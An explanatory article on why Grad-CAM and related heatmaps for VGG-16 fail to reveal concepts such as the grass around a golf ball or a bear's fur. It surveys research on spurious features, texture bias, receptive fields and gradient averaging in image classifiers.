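# Why saliency maps miss the grass around a golf ball and the fur of a bear, and how concept attribution measures them

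## What was seen in the golf ball and bear images

An image classifier is a program that scores a photograph against a set of classes, such as "golf ball" or "bear". A saliency map, or heatmap, is an overlay that colours each location in the photograph by its estimated importance for the predicted class. People use these maps to check what a prediction is based on, for instance whether the label "golf ball" came from the ball or from something else in the picture.

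*Visual-TCAV* (De Santis, Campi and colleagues, 2026) compared two common heatmap methods with a new method that scores concepts, meaning visual properties that a person can name, such as grass or fur. In a photograph of a golf ball, the heatmaps mainly highlighted the ball and did not reveal the grass, which the new method rated "somewhat relevant" to the prediction. They also could not show whether the network had recognised the ball's dimples, its spherical shape or both, because the two occupy the same part of the picture. In a photograph of a bear, one heatmap highlighted the head and feet, but neither method revealed the importance of fur, which the new method rated "highly significant".

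The two heatmap methods were Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients. Grad-CAM adds up the network's internal detector responses, each weighted by its importance for the class. Integrated Gradients adds up the score's sensitivity along a path from a blank reference to the real input. Grad-CAM was the one that picked out the bear's head and feet.

This is a small observation. De Santis and colleagues showed one image per class and presented the comparison as qualitative. In both cases the classifier was VGG-16, a 2014 network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They computed every map at the network's last convolutional layer, for the class the network had predicted. Neither image has an independent ground truth for how much the grass or fur contributed to the prediction. "Somewhat relevant" and "highly significant" are readings of the new method's own score, so if that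 score is wrong, the heatmaps may not have missed anything.

In the same comparison, the heatmaps did reasonably well on a church interior, again with VGG-16. Integrated Gradients highlighted mainly the pews, and Grad-CAM highlighted the pews and, more faintly, the arches. The concept scores also ranked pews above arches. It probably helps that pews and arches are large and sit in different parts of the picture, unlike dimples and roundness.

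### From pixels to a class score

VGG-16 is one of a family of convolutional networks built by Simonyan and Zisserman (2014), in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, to find out how much depth improves accuracy. It passes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels through thirteen convolutional layers, followed by three "fully connected" layers. Each layer takes in grids of numbers and puts out new ones.

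A convolutional layer slides filters, which are small blocks of learned weights, across the incoming grids of numbers. In VGG-16, each filter is three positions wide and three high. At each position, the layer multiplies the incoming numbers by the filter's weights, adds up the products and replaces any negative result with zero. The result is high where the filter's pattern is present. The results of one filter over all positions form a grid called a feature map, or channel.

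The first layer of VGG-16 produces 64 feature maps, and the number grows to 512 in the later layers. The maps also shrink, because the network has five pooling steps that each keep only the largest number in every two-by-two block. Four of these steps come before the last convolutional layer, where the picture of the golf ball has become 512 feature maps of 14 by 14 cells each.

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, examined what these detectors respond to in a shallower network of eight layers. They projected the strongest responses of a feature map back to pixels to see which structures had caused them. The second layer responded to corners and combinations of edge and colour, the third to textures such as mesh, the fourth to things like dog faces and birds' legs, and the fifth to whole objects.

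The nine image patches that most strongly activated one feature map in the fifth layer seemed to have little in common. The projections showed that the feature map was responding to the grass in the background rather than the objects in front. So a network trained only on class labels can learn to detect grass. If VGG-16 has a similar grass detector, its feature map for the golf ball photograph would have high values around the ball and low values on it.

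After the convolutional part, the fully connected layers combine the numbers from all positions and all channels. The last of them puts out 1,000 numbers, one for each ImageNet class. Each of these is a logit, the raw score of a class. A final step called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_k \exp S_k}$$

Here $S_c$ is the logit of class $c$, and the sum runs over all classes. Heatmap methods commonly use the logit rather than the probability. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) did the same when they generated images to represent a class in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. They used the logit to isolate the class, since its probability can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall. For example, the probability of "golf ball" might rise because the evidence for "ping-pong ball" had weakened, with no new evidence for a golf ball.

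In this design, the golf ball logit can depend on patterns around the ball as well as on it. Each of the about 1.3 million training photographs has a class label, but the label doesn't mark where the object is. Training adjusts the weights so that the right class tends to score highest, and any pattern in the photograph can contribute to that score.

### From the score to a map

Most heatmap methods use a gradient to relate the logit back to the picture. The gradient of the golf ball logit with respect to a pixel is the rate at which the logit would change if that pixel's value changed slightly. Simonyan and colleagues made one of the earliest saliency maps for convolutional networks directly from these gradients.

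Their reasoning starts with a simpler classifier, in which the score is just a weighted sum of pixel values. There the size of each weight gives the importance of its pixel. A deep network isn't a weighted sum, but close to one particular image $I_0$ a weighted sum can approximate it:

$$S_c(I) \approx w^{T} I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

The vector $w$ is the gradient, with one entry for each colour value of each pixel, and $b$ is a constant. The map's value at each pixel is the largest absolute value among the gradient entries for its three colours. One backward pass through the network gives all of these values. In the map for the golf ball photograph, a pixel is bright if a small change to it would move the golf ball logit a lot.

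A method can also take the gradient with respect to each cell of each feature map inside the network, instead of each pixel. Computing a map "at the last convolutional layer" means doing this with that layer's feature maps. For VGG-16, the result is a 14 by 14 grid of values, which software enlarges to cover the photograph.

Simonyan and colleagues expected the salient pixels to match the location of the object. They tested this by using the maps to draw boxes around objects in the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest. Their error rate was 46.4%, using a network trained only on class labels. The winner, which was not restricted to class labels, had an error rate of 29.9%.

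The expectation carried over to later methods. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) wrote that a good visual explanation should localise the target category in the image. Part of their evidence was a localisation error of 56.51% on VGG-16, against 61.12% for the older gradient maps. They also tested whether the maps were faithful to the network. But judged by localisation, a map that stays on the golf ball is better than one that spreads onto the grass, even if the network used the grass.

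### A missed place and an unnamed property

The grass and the fur are usually mentioned together, as two concepts that the heatmaps failed to reveal. They are different failures, though.

If the grass around the golf ball contributed to the score, the saliency map is missing a region, because it shows little or no colour there. This kind of error could be checked, at least in principle, by covering the grass, leaving the ball alone and seeing whether the logit falls.

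Because of VGG-16's filters and pooling steps, a single cell in the last convolutional layer can draw on a window of 196 by 196 pixels, which is most of the picture. A cell over the ball may therefore carry some information about the grass next to it, so colour on the ball could in theory partly reflect the influence of the grass.

Fur covers the bear, so a saliency map could colour the entire animal and be right about the location. A viewer still wouldn't know whether the network had responded to the fur, the outline of the body or the brown colour, because the map doesn't name the property, however much of the picture it colours.

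In the published bear image, Grad-CAM emphasised the head and feet more than the fur on the rest of the body. Simonyan and colleagues had already warned that a saliency map might capture only the most discriminative part of an object. Even on the head and feet, the map did not identify fur as the highlighted feature.

Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, describe the same gap as one between "where" and "what". They say an ordinary map shows only the combined contributions of many internal processes. In their example, the map for a bird called a northern flicker highlights the black eye and the red stripe on the head. It doesn't show whether the colour or the shape of these parts determined the prediction, or how much the dotted feathers mattered by comparison.

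They also report a case similar to the bear. Using VGG-16 and a photograph of a dog, they traced the prediction back through one channel at a time and found that a channel they identified with fur was more relevant to "dog" than one they identified with eyes. This ordering isn't obvious from the usual single map. The finding comes from a different method and image, so it can't confirm the score for the bear's fur, but it makes it less likely that the problem is peculiar to one research group's technique.

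Selvaraju and colleagues, who introduced Grad-CAM, noted a version of this problem. They observed that their map easily locates a cat, but its low resolution leaves it unclear why the network predicted "tiger cat" in particular. They combined the coarse map with a finer one that brings out stripes, pointy ears and eyes. This helps when the properties are small parts in different places, but much less when they belong to the same surface.

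Dimples and spherical shape are the clearest example of this, because every dimple on a golf ball lies on the sphere. Suppose a heatmap gives some cell on the ball a value of 0.8 (an invented number). Dimples might account for 0.7 and roundness for 0.1, or the other way round, and the map would look the same. With one number per location, the two parts can't be recovered from their sum. If a map coloured only the rim of the ball, where roundness is most visible, a viewer might guess that shape mattered, but the map would not have measured this.

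De Santis and colleagues found the same difficulty on a larger scale in a classifier trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. The heatmaps for different portraits, especially those from Grad-CAM, were so similar that it was hard to tell whether the network had learned to recognise a beard, lipstick or a suit.

### The two questions that follow

The classifier may detect grass and fur without relying on them to identify the class. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across photographs and recorded how the probability of the correct class changed with the square's position. In one picture with several objects, the strongest feature map in the fifth layer responded to people's faces, but the probability of the correct class depended on the dog. Similarly, a strong response to grass would not show that grass raised the golf ball logit. If grass did not raise the logit, the heatmap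 correctly left the grass blank, and the concept score needs explaining instead.

If the classifier does use the grass and the fur, the reason the heatmap doesn't show this must lie in how each method turns thousands of internal numbers into one value per location. The reason may differ between the two concepts. It has to explain how grass outside the ball can contribute to the classification yet get so little colour, and how fur that covers the whole animal can matter a great deal while the map highlights mainly the head and feet.

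## Whether classifiers use grass and fur

Researchers can test whether a classifier uses grass or fur, without relying on heatmaps or concept scores, by varying an object's surroundings or surface and checking whether its prediction changes. They have done this for many classes, mostly with networks other than VGG-16.

### Surroundings

In the best-known example, cows in training photographs mostly stand on green pasture, and a classifier trained on them can fail to recognise a cow on a beach. Singla and Feizi (2021) cite this case in *Salient ImageNet* and look for others in ImageNet. They call a feature "core" if it is always part of the object and "spurious" if it tends to appear with the object without being part of it. By this definition, a bear's fur is core and the grass around a golf ball is spurious.

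Singla and Feizi started from an adversarially trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network whose training included images altered to mislead it. In such networks, single neurons in the layer before the logits often respond to properties people can recognise. For each of 232 classes, they took the five neurons that contributed most to the class's logit on average. Crowd workers judged whether each neuron responded to the main object, to separate objects or to the background. They judged 160 of the 1,160 pairs of class and neuron spurious, and 93 classes had at least one spurious pair.

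For each case, Singla and Feizi selected the 65 training photographs of the class that activated the neuron most strongly. They used the neuron's activation map as a mask $m$, with values between 0 and 1, and added random noise $z$ where the mask was high:

$$x' = x + \sigma\,(z \odot m)$$

Here $x$ is the photograph, $\odot$ multiplies the noise and the mask position by position, and $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise. At $\sigma = 0.25$ a person can still see what is in the picture. They then measured how much the accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 fell.

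For "drake", a male duck, the network classified 95.4% of the clean photographs correctly. Noise on any spurious region, such as the water, lowered this accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on any core region, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6 points. Drakes are an extreme case, but across four standard networks, noise on spurious regions had about the same effect on average as noise on core regions.

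This test depends partly on an explanation method, because the masks are activation heatmaps, although they come from a different network. Noise may also confuse a network by adding a pattern of its own. Singla and Feizi chose noise over black patches because black patches don't appear in the training images, and noise probably has the same problem to a lesser degree. Still, if the network didn't use the water, it's hard to see why noise there would do so much more damage than noise on the duck.

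Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, took the opposite approach and looked for photographs that show the surroundings without the object. They call a spurious feature harmful if it alone is enough to make the classifier predict the class. For example, several networks label a bird feeder "hummingbird" when there is no bird, and even when there are bees on it, although "bee" is also an ImageNet class. Networks can also label graffiti "freight car" and eucalyptus leaves "koala". Neuhaus and colleagues also cite earlier work by Xiao and colleagues as evidence that networks are biased towards the background.

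To find these features, they split each class's logit into contributions from different combinations of neurons. One person then checked which combinations responded to something other than the object, and a second person reviewed the choices. They found 322 spurious features in 233 classes. For each of 100 features, all from different classes, they collected 75 photographs from OpenImages, a collection of nine million. Two people had to agree that each photograph contained the feature but not the object. They called the dataset Spurious ImageNet.

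They scored each network by the chance that it gives a higher class probability to a random ordinary test photograph of the class than to a random one of these photographs, which don't contain the object. This score is known as AUC. A network that didn't depend on the spurious features should score 1. A ResNet-50 averaged 0.851 over the 100 classes, and the best network trained only on the usual 1,000-class ImageNet averaged 0.882. Training first on a larger version of ImageNet raised the best average to 0.921.

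A network can have a high AUC and still make many errors. One of the networks with extra training scored 0.93 on the class "quill", yet it labelled as "quill" more than 70% of the photographs that showed handwriting but no quill.

Neuhaus and colleagues included only photographs that at least two of four classifiers had got wrong, so their dataset can't be used to estimate how common such errors are. As a check, they gathered ten photographs each of bird feeders, US flags and canal scenes without using a classifier to select them. Their adversarially trained network labelled six of the feeders "hummingbird", seven of the flags "flagpole" and eight of the canal scenes "gondola". The sample is small and the network fairly inaccurate, but the results suggest that the selection method did not create the errors.

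The case closest to the golf ball is probably the ice hockey puck. In many photographs of the class "puck", the puck is tiny or out of view. The classifier labeled all the Spurious ImageNet photographs for this class as "puck", although they show hockey without a puck, and Neuhaus and colleagues conclude that it had never learned the object. A golf ball on a fairway can be just as small, so a network could plausibly learn the grass instead of the ball. This is only an analogy, since the examples they discuss don't include golf balls or bears.

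The grass could also matter without being harmful in their sense. A classifier might never label an empty lawn "golf ball", but still give that label a higher logit when a ball is on a lawn than when the same ball is on a carpet. A rating of "somewhat relevant" requires only this weaker influence.

Dependence on surroundings is not confined to older classifiers. Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, tested multimodal language models, which answer questions about pictures. For each object, GPT-4 suggests things that often appear with it, such as a road for a fire hydrant. An object detector then ranks photographs of the object by how confidently it finds each of these cues. The model under test gets the photographs at the top and bottom of the ranking, with three differently worded questions about whether the object is there. The accuracy gap is the difference between the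 two groups:

$$\text{gap} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{cue present}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{cue absent}}$$

Hosseini and colleagues kept the cue with the largest gap for each object and averaged over objects. On the 100 classes of Spurious ImageNet, Qwen3.5-9B, a small model from February 2026, was 97.0% accurate with the cue and 83.3% without it. GPT-4o-mini, an older model, dropped from 95.7% to 83.8%. The cues also led to false alarms. In photographs without the object, Qwen3.5-9B reported it 18.8% of the time with the cue and 1.9% without it.

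The result is weaker because the two groups contain different photographs. A fire hydrant in a warehouse may also be smaller, darker or of an unusual type. Choosing the largest gap from a list of candidate cues also raises the average, although the gaps were larger than a random baseline would give.

Another of their experiments comes closer to editing the picture. They removed the image patches covering the object before the model processed them, leaving only the surroundings. Qwen2-VL still reported the object in 50.2% of photographs with the cue and 37.2% of those without it. Some of these reports may be due to the hole, which can have the outline of the missing object.

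Given all this, VGG-16 probably uses surroundings to some extent. It was trained on the same ImageNet photographs as many of these networks, and Neuhaus and colleagues attribute the problem mainly to the training set rather than to the classifier. But these experiments don't show whether it specifically uses grass to recognise golf balls.

### Texture

Fur is part of the bear, so experiments on surroundings reveal little about it, and the relevant question is how much networks depend on texture. For several years the standard answer came from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (CNNs are convolutional neural networks), by Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018). They used a technique called style transfer to repaint photographs of objects from 16 categories, including bear, with textures from other categories. Many of the textures were patches of animal skin or fur. One image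 shows a cat with elephant skin, which a network can classify as "cat" by its shape or "elephant" by its texture.

When VGG-16 gave one of these two answers, its answer matched the texture 82.8% of the time, the highest share among the four networks in the main comparison. ResNet-50 came next with 77.9%. People chose the shape 95.9% of the time. These shares exclude answers that matched neither cue, and a substantial fraction of the images were hard for both people and networks to recognise. The shares are also averages over categories, so they don't give a figure for bears.

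At face value this supports the high score for fur, since it concerns the same network. But Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raise three objections to the design:

- The repainting did not isolate texture. It also brought in colour and pieces of contour from the other category, so a network that answered "elephant" may have responded to those.
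- The new texture covered the background as well as the object. Convolutional networks add up evidence from all positions, and this gave the texture's category a much larger share of the picture than the shape's.
- People answered by clicking on icons that showed the outline of each category, which may have nudged them towards shape.

They also object to forcing a choice between cues. A conflict between two cues shows which one the network follows, but not necessarily how much it relies on each in an ordinary photograph. This second objection seems especially relevant here because a bear's fur covers only the bear, so a network that follows fur when it fills the whole picture might rely on it less in a normal photograph.

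Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy fell. They used 50 photographs from each of 16 broad categories. They suppressed texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths fine detail but largely keeps strong edges. They suppressed global shape, the overall outline, by cutting each picture into a three-by-three grid and shuffling the squares. A six-by-six grid also breaks up local shape, such as the form of an ear or a wheel. They removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale. Twenty people saw the same images for a fifth of a second each.

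The table gives the accuracy that remained under each change, as a percentage of the accuracy on the original photographs.

| | Texture suppressed | Global shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed | Colour suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 98 | 97 | 76 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 80 | 83 | 28 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87 | 94 | 62 | 95 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 93 | 95 | 65 | 97 |
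| EfficientNet | 89 | 87 | 24 | 99 |
| CLIP ViT | 95 | 96 | 76 | 98 |

Breaking up local shape hurt the standard ResNet-50 far more than smoothing away texture did. Humans showed the same pattern, but their losses were much smaller. Modern training brought ResNet-50 closer to the human results, and ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network, was slightly closer still. CLIP ViT, a transformer trained on pairs of images and text, came closest. But EfficientNet, also a later network, lost even more than the standard ResNet-50 when local shape was broken up.

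A shuffled bear would still have its fur, though in the wrong places, because each square of the six-by-six grid is about 37 pixels wide in a photograph 224 pixels wide. If surface texture were usually enough for the standard ResNet-50 to classify a picture, it should not have lost 72% of its accuracy when the pictures were shuffled.

The table makes the comparison between texture and shape look more even than it is. By Burgert and colleagues' metrics, the bilateral filter left about 52% of the texture, while the six-by-six shuffle left about 18% of the shape. The metrics don't share a scale, but the filter does seem to be gentler. Shuffling also adds artificial edges between the squares. In a control with an eight-by-eight grid, the standard ResNet-50 kept 54% of its accuracy when only such edges were added to unshuffled pictures, and 7% when the squares were actually shuffled. The edges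 may therefore explain part of the loss, but not all of it.

Texture mattered more in a finer test with all 1,000 ImageNet classes, where a network has to tell one breed of dog from another. A ResNet-50 kept 62% of its accuracy on average when texture was suppressed, and 24% when local shape was suppressed. It relied more on local shape than on texture in 88% of the classes. Burgert and colleagues list the Chesapeake Bay retriever, the stingray and the bath towel among the classes with unusually high reliance on texture. They don't mention bears. VGG-16 was not among the twelve networks they tested, and it may well depend on texture more than ResNet-50 does, as it did in the earlier experiment.

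Even a result for VGG-16 on bears would not show what a high fur score means. Burgert and colleagues define texture as repetitive patterns and fine surface detail. Photographs of fur show these, but they also show tufts, strands that run in one direction and usually a characteristic colour. By their definitions, the edges of a tuft might count as local shape, and brown counts as colour. A detector labelled "fur" because it responds to photographs of fur could depend on any of these features. A network could therefore rely mainly on local shape, as Burgert and colleagues conclude, and still get a high fur score for a bear.

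Accuracy is also a coarse measure for this purpose. Suppose smoothing the fur lowers the bear logit a good deal, but the head and outline still keep "bear" in first place. Accuracy would not change, even though the fur contributed to the score.

### Editing the two photographs

None of these experiments measures how much the grass or the fur contributed to VGG-16's score in the two published photographs. A direct test would edit the photographs and record the logit. For the golf ball, the researcher would keep the pixels of the ball, replace the grass with something else and compute:

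$$\Delta = S(x) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} S(x_i)$$

$S$ is the golf ball logit, $x$ is the original photograph, and $x_1$ to $x_n$ are versions with different backgrounds, such as sand, gravel and carpet. Several backgrounds are necessary because any single one might raise or lower the logit for reasons unrelated to the missing grass. Another version should replace the grass with grass from a different photograph, to show how much of the change in the logit comes from the editing.

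Suppose the logit is 20 for the original image, 19.8 on the other lawn and 17 on average on the remaining backgrounds (all invented numbers). Then the grass probably contributed to the logit, and a heatmap that left it blank missed that contribution. If the logit stayed close to 20 on every background, the heatmap would look right, but the result would not be conclusive, because either the ball or the grass alone may be enough to keep the logit high.

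For the bear, the researcher would smooth the fur inside the animal's outline without changing the head shape, the outline or the average colour. They would also apply the same filter to an equally large part of the background, to check whether smoothing lowers the logit anywhere in the image. A separate version would keep the fur's detail and remove its colour.

Both tests would need many photographs, since a result for one golf ball or one bear might not hold for others. A researcher could also remove a concept from the network's internal activations instead of the image, but would first have to decide which activations represent it. Editing the photograph avoids that step and can separate properties of fur, such as colour and texture. If smoothing the coat barely changed the bear logit but turning it grey lowered the logit a lot, the network would probably be using the fur's colour more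 than its texture.

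## What class-activation maps add up and what they hide

Class-activation maps, including Grad-CAM, are heatmaps made from a weighted sum of a layer's feature maps. The original method, CAM, only works on networks with particular final layers, but on those networks its map accounts for the whole logit. Some of this information is lost when the map is displayed, and some is lost in the step from CAM to Grad-CAM.

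### From CAM to Grad-CAM

CAM comes from Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*. They used networks in which "global average pooling" follows the last convolutional layer. This step replaces each feature map with its average over all positions. A single fully connected layer then computes each logit as a weighted sum of the averages:

$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c \, \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}^k$$

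Here $A_{ij}^k$ is the value of feature map $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$, $Z$ is the number of positions, and $w_k^c$ is the weight that connects feature map $k$ to class $c$. Zhou and colleagues set the usual added constant to zero. Swapping the order of the sums gives the class-activation map $M^c$:

$$S_c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} M_{ij}^c, \qquad M_{ij}^c = \sum_k w_k^c A_{ij}^k$$

The cells of the map add up to the logit, apart from the factor $1/Z$. If a grass detector responds in ten cells and has a positive weight for "golf ball", those ten cells contain exactly what the detector added to the logit.

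VGG-16 has three fully connected layers and no global average pooling, so CAM can't be applied to it directly. Zhou and colleagues removed everything after its last convolutional layer, added a new convolutional layer, global average pooling and one fully connected layer, and trained the modified network further on ImageNet. The classification error rose only slightly, from 31.2% to 33.4%, but the map now explains the modified network rather than the one that originally recognised the golf ball.

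Grad-CAM works without retraining. Selvaraju and colleagues replaced the weight $w_k^c$ with the average gradient of the logit over all positions in a feature map:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right)$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Software enlarges the result, $L^c$, by interpolating between neighbouring cells. It also rescales the values to between 0 and 1, as Selvaraju and colleagues describe in a shorter paper on the method.

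In a network of the kind CAM requires, every position in a feature map has the same gradient, $w_k^c / Z$. Averaging the gradients therefore changes nothing, and Grad-CAM gives the same map as CAM except for a constant factor and the removal of negative values. In VGG-16, the gradients differ from one position to the next, so averaging discards those differences. But some information is lost even when the weights are exactly right.

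### A third of the score at 5% brightness

In an invented example, a CAM-type network classifies a photograph of a golf ball. In its class-activation map, one cell on the ball has a value of 4.0, ten cells of grass have 0.2 each, and all other cells are zero. The map adds up to 6.0, and the grass supplies 2.0 of that. Without the grass's 2.0, the logit would be a third lower.

For display, the software divides every value by the largest one. The ball cell becomes 1.0 and each grass cell becomes 0.05, which is hard to tell from zero on most colour scales. Enlarging the map doesn't help, because it only smooths the values between cells. A viewer sees a bright spot on the ball and reasonably but wrongly concludes that the grass hardly mattered.

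The colour depends on the heat in each cell, while the contribution to the score depends on the total. If a concept contributes $T$ in total, spread evenly over $n$ cells, and the peak of the map is $P$, its brightness is

$$b = \frac{T}{nP}$$

For the grass in this example to reach even 20% of the peak brightness, it would have to contribute 8.0 to the logit, twice as much as the ball. If the grass covered 150 cells at 0.2 each, it would supply 30 of the logit's 34, or 88%, but its brightness would still be 5% of the peak.

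Researchers who use these maps to draw boxes around objects deliberately discard low values. Zhou and colleagues kept only the cells above 20% of the peak, and Selvaraju and colleagues used 15%. Either threshold would remove all of the grass, which is useful for locating the ball.

Because each map is scaled by its own peak, a given colour also has no fixed meaning. If the ball cell were zero, the same grass cells would appear at full brightness. De Santis and colleagues measured a related effect in maps that show where a network detects a concept, whatever the class. They used photographs, some stamped with a letter. When they scaled each map by its own minimum and maximum, the map for the letter "C" averaged 0.44 on photographs without that letter. With a fixed range taken from example images, the average fell to 0.003. These were not class-activation maps, but scaling those by their own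 range should exaggerate weak values in the same way.

For a CAM-type network, you can simply add up the values in a region instead of judging it by colour. The sum over the grass divided by the sum over the whole map is the share of the logit that those cells supply. This doesn't work for Grad-CAM on VGG-16, where the cells need not add up to the logit.

Removing negative values can also hide a contribution. Suppose grass adds 0.2 to a cell and a fence in the same place subtracts 0.3. The cell's value is −0.1, which ReLU sets to zero, so the map shows neither the grass's support for the class nor the fence's evidence against it. Selvaraju and colleagues included this step because they wanted only features that support the class and because maps without it were worse at locating objects. They also propose a separate map with the sign of the gradients reversed, which highlights regions that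 lower the score. Together, the two maps would reveal the fence but not the grass.

### Fur, head shape and colour in one number

A class-activation map adds up the 512 feature maps of VGG-16's last convolutional layer, leaving one number per cell, so it can't separate a bear's fur from the shape of its head, or a golf ball's dimples from its roundness.

Zhou and colleagues ranked the feature maps in a modified version of AlexNet, an older network with eight layers, by their weight for each class. For the Lakeland terrier, a breed of dog, the important maps included one that detects dog faces and another that detects body fur. The network has a separate weight for each, but its class-activation map adds them together and loses the distinction.

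For the bear, this addition and the scaling problem can together make fur look less important than it is. Suppose the animal covers 40 cells and a fur detector contributes 0.5 in each, while a head detector contributes 2.0 in each of four cells (again invented numbers). Fur supplies 20 of the total of 28, or 71%. But the head cells each have a value of 2.5, because fur and head shape are added there, while the other body cells have only 0.5. The map shows a bright head on a body at 20% of the peak, although fur contributed far more than head shape.

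This resembles the published picture, in which Grad-CAM highlighted the bear's head and feet. The example shows only that fur can contribute a lot even when the map highlights the head. It doesn't prove that the bear's fur mattered, since the map would look the same if the 0.5 in each body cell came from the brown colour or the outline.

Looking at the feature maps one by one might not fully separate the fur either. In *Visualizing and Comparing Convolutional Neural Networks*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2014) examined which image patches VGG-16 represents in similar ways. In the eighth of its thirteen convolutional layers, patches of animal fur formed one group and patches of water another. In the last convolutional layer, the groups were things such as cars, insects and dog faces, and the feature maps that responded most to dog faces corresponded to dogs of different appearance or in different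 poses. By that layer, some of the information about fur may be part of detectors for whole furry heads. This evidence comes from a handful of selected groups, so it only suggests that a method for scoring fur has to combine many feature maps or use an earlier layer.

### Grass recorded at the ball

In VGG-16, heat on the ball need not come from the ball, although we have assumed so far that it does. Each cell draws on a window 196 pixels wide, called its receptive field. This window covers about 77% of the picture's area for a cell in the middle, but much less for a cell in a corner, where most of the window lies outside the picture.

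The pixels in this window don't all influence the cell equally. According to *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017), a pixel near the centre can affect the cell through many paths, and one near the edge through very few. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Context-Aware Single-Shot Detector*, measured this influence in a VGG-16 that served as the base of an object detector. They slid a small cover across the pictures and recorded how much the values in each layer changed. For the last convolutional layer, the area with an above-average effect was about 104 pixels wide and covered roughly 22% of a 224-by-224-pixel photograph.

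So "most of the picture" is correct as an upper limit but overstates what a cell mainly depends on. The smaller figure is still large compared with many golf balls. A ball 60 pixels across fills about a quarter of a window 104 pixels wide, and the rest may be grass. A feature map could learn to respond to a white, round object on a green surface. All of its heat would then appear on the ball, even though removing the grass would weaken the response.

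In that case, the value of 4.0 on the ball in the earlier example depends partly on the grass, so a third of the logit underestimates the grass's influence. Adding up the grass cells would not reveal this. Conversely, a warm cell on the lawn next to the ball may get its value from the ball's edge.

Yu and colleagues reconstructed images from each layer of VGG-16 and AlexNet, and these suggested that VGG-16 keeps less unrelated background in its last convolutional layer. If the grass around the golf ball looks faint at this layer, the network may have discarded it as irrelevant or merged it into the response at the ball. The class-activation map can't show which happened, but editing the photograph could.

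Later networks can have even larger windows. *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* (2021) lists theoretical receptive fields of 427 pixels for one variant of ResNet-50 and 1,451 for ResNet-152, both wider than the usual input. But the areas with real influence levelled off in the deeper networks instead of growing in step with depth.

### When averaging puts evidence in the wrong place

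VGG-16's first fully connected layer has a separate weight for every position in every feature map, so grass at the bottom of the picture can raise the golf ball logit while grass at the top lowers it. Grad-CAM misses this difference because it gives each feature map a single weight, the gradient averaged over all positions.

The table uses invented values for a four-cell map to illustrate the problem. A grass detector responds only in the two bottom cells, where the gradient is positive. The gradient is negative in the two top cells.

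| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response to grass | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient of the logit | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Gradient times response | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Average gradient times response | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the score is a weighted sum of these cells, the grass adds 1.2 to it. But Grad-CAM leaves the detector out of its map because the detector's average gradient is zero. The gradients in the top cells cancel those in the bottom cells, even though the top cells contain no grass and so add nothing to the score.

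Averaging can also make a region appear to contribute to the score when it doesn't. If the gradients are 0.3 in the top cells and zero in the bottom cells, the grass contributes nothing. But the average gradient is 0.15, so Grad-CAM gives each grass cell a value of 0.3.

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, correct this by leaving out the average. Their method, HiResCAM, multiplies each value in a feature map by the gradient at the same position and only then adds up the feature maps:

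$$H^c = \sum_k \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k} \odot A^k$$

For the grass detector, this gives the third row of the table. If a network has a single fully connected layer after its last convolutional layer, the gradients are that layer's weights. The cells of the HiResCAM map then add up to the logit, apart from a constant. Draelos and Carin prove that in this case the map highlights exactly the locations that raise the score.

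If global average pooling comes before that single layer, CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM all produce the same map once scaled for display. Draelos and Carin name ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet as networks of this kind. Switching methods at the last convolutional layer of these networks would not make faint grass any brighter on the map.

The proof doesn't cover VGG-16, the network in the golf ball and bear comparison. Draelos and Carin say that neither Grad-CAM nor HiResCAM has a guarantee for networks with several fully connected layers. One reason is that these layers also replace negative values with zero, so a gradient describes only small changes around the current image. The last pooling step also gives all but the largest value in each block of a feature map a gradient of zero. HiResCAM would keep the gradient where it occurs, while Grad-CAM spreads it over the whole feature map. HiResCAM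 is therefore a sensible check on a VGG-16 map, but it can't show for certain what the network used.

Draelos and Carin tested Grad-CAM and HiResCAM on photographs from PASCAL VOC, which has 20 object classes. They used variants of ResNet and DenseNet without global average pooling, so that the two methods could produce different maps. Grad-CAM's maps differed from the true contributions in all 20 classes. HiResCAM's error was zero, but the proof guarantees this, so it isn't independent evidence.

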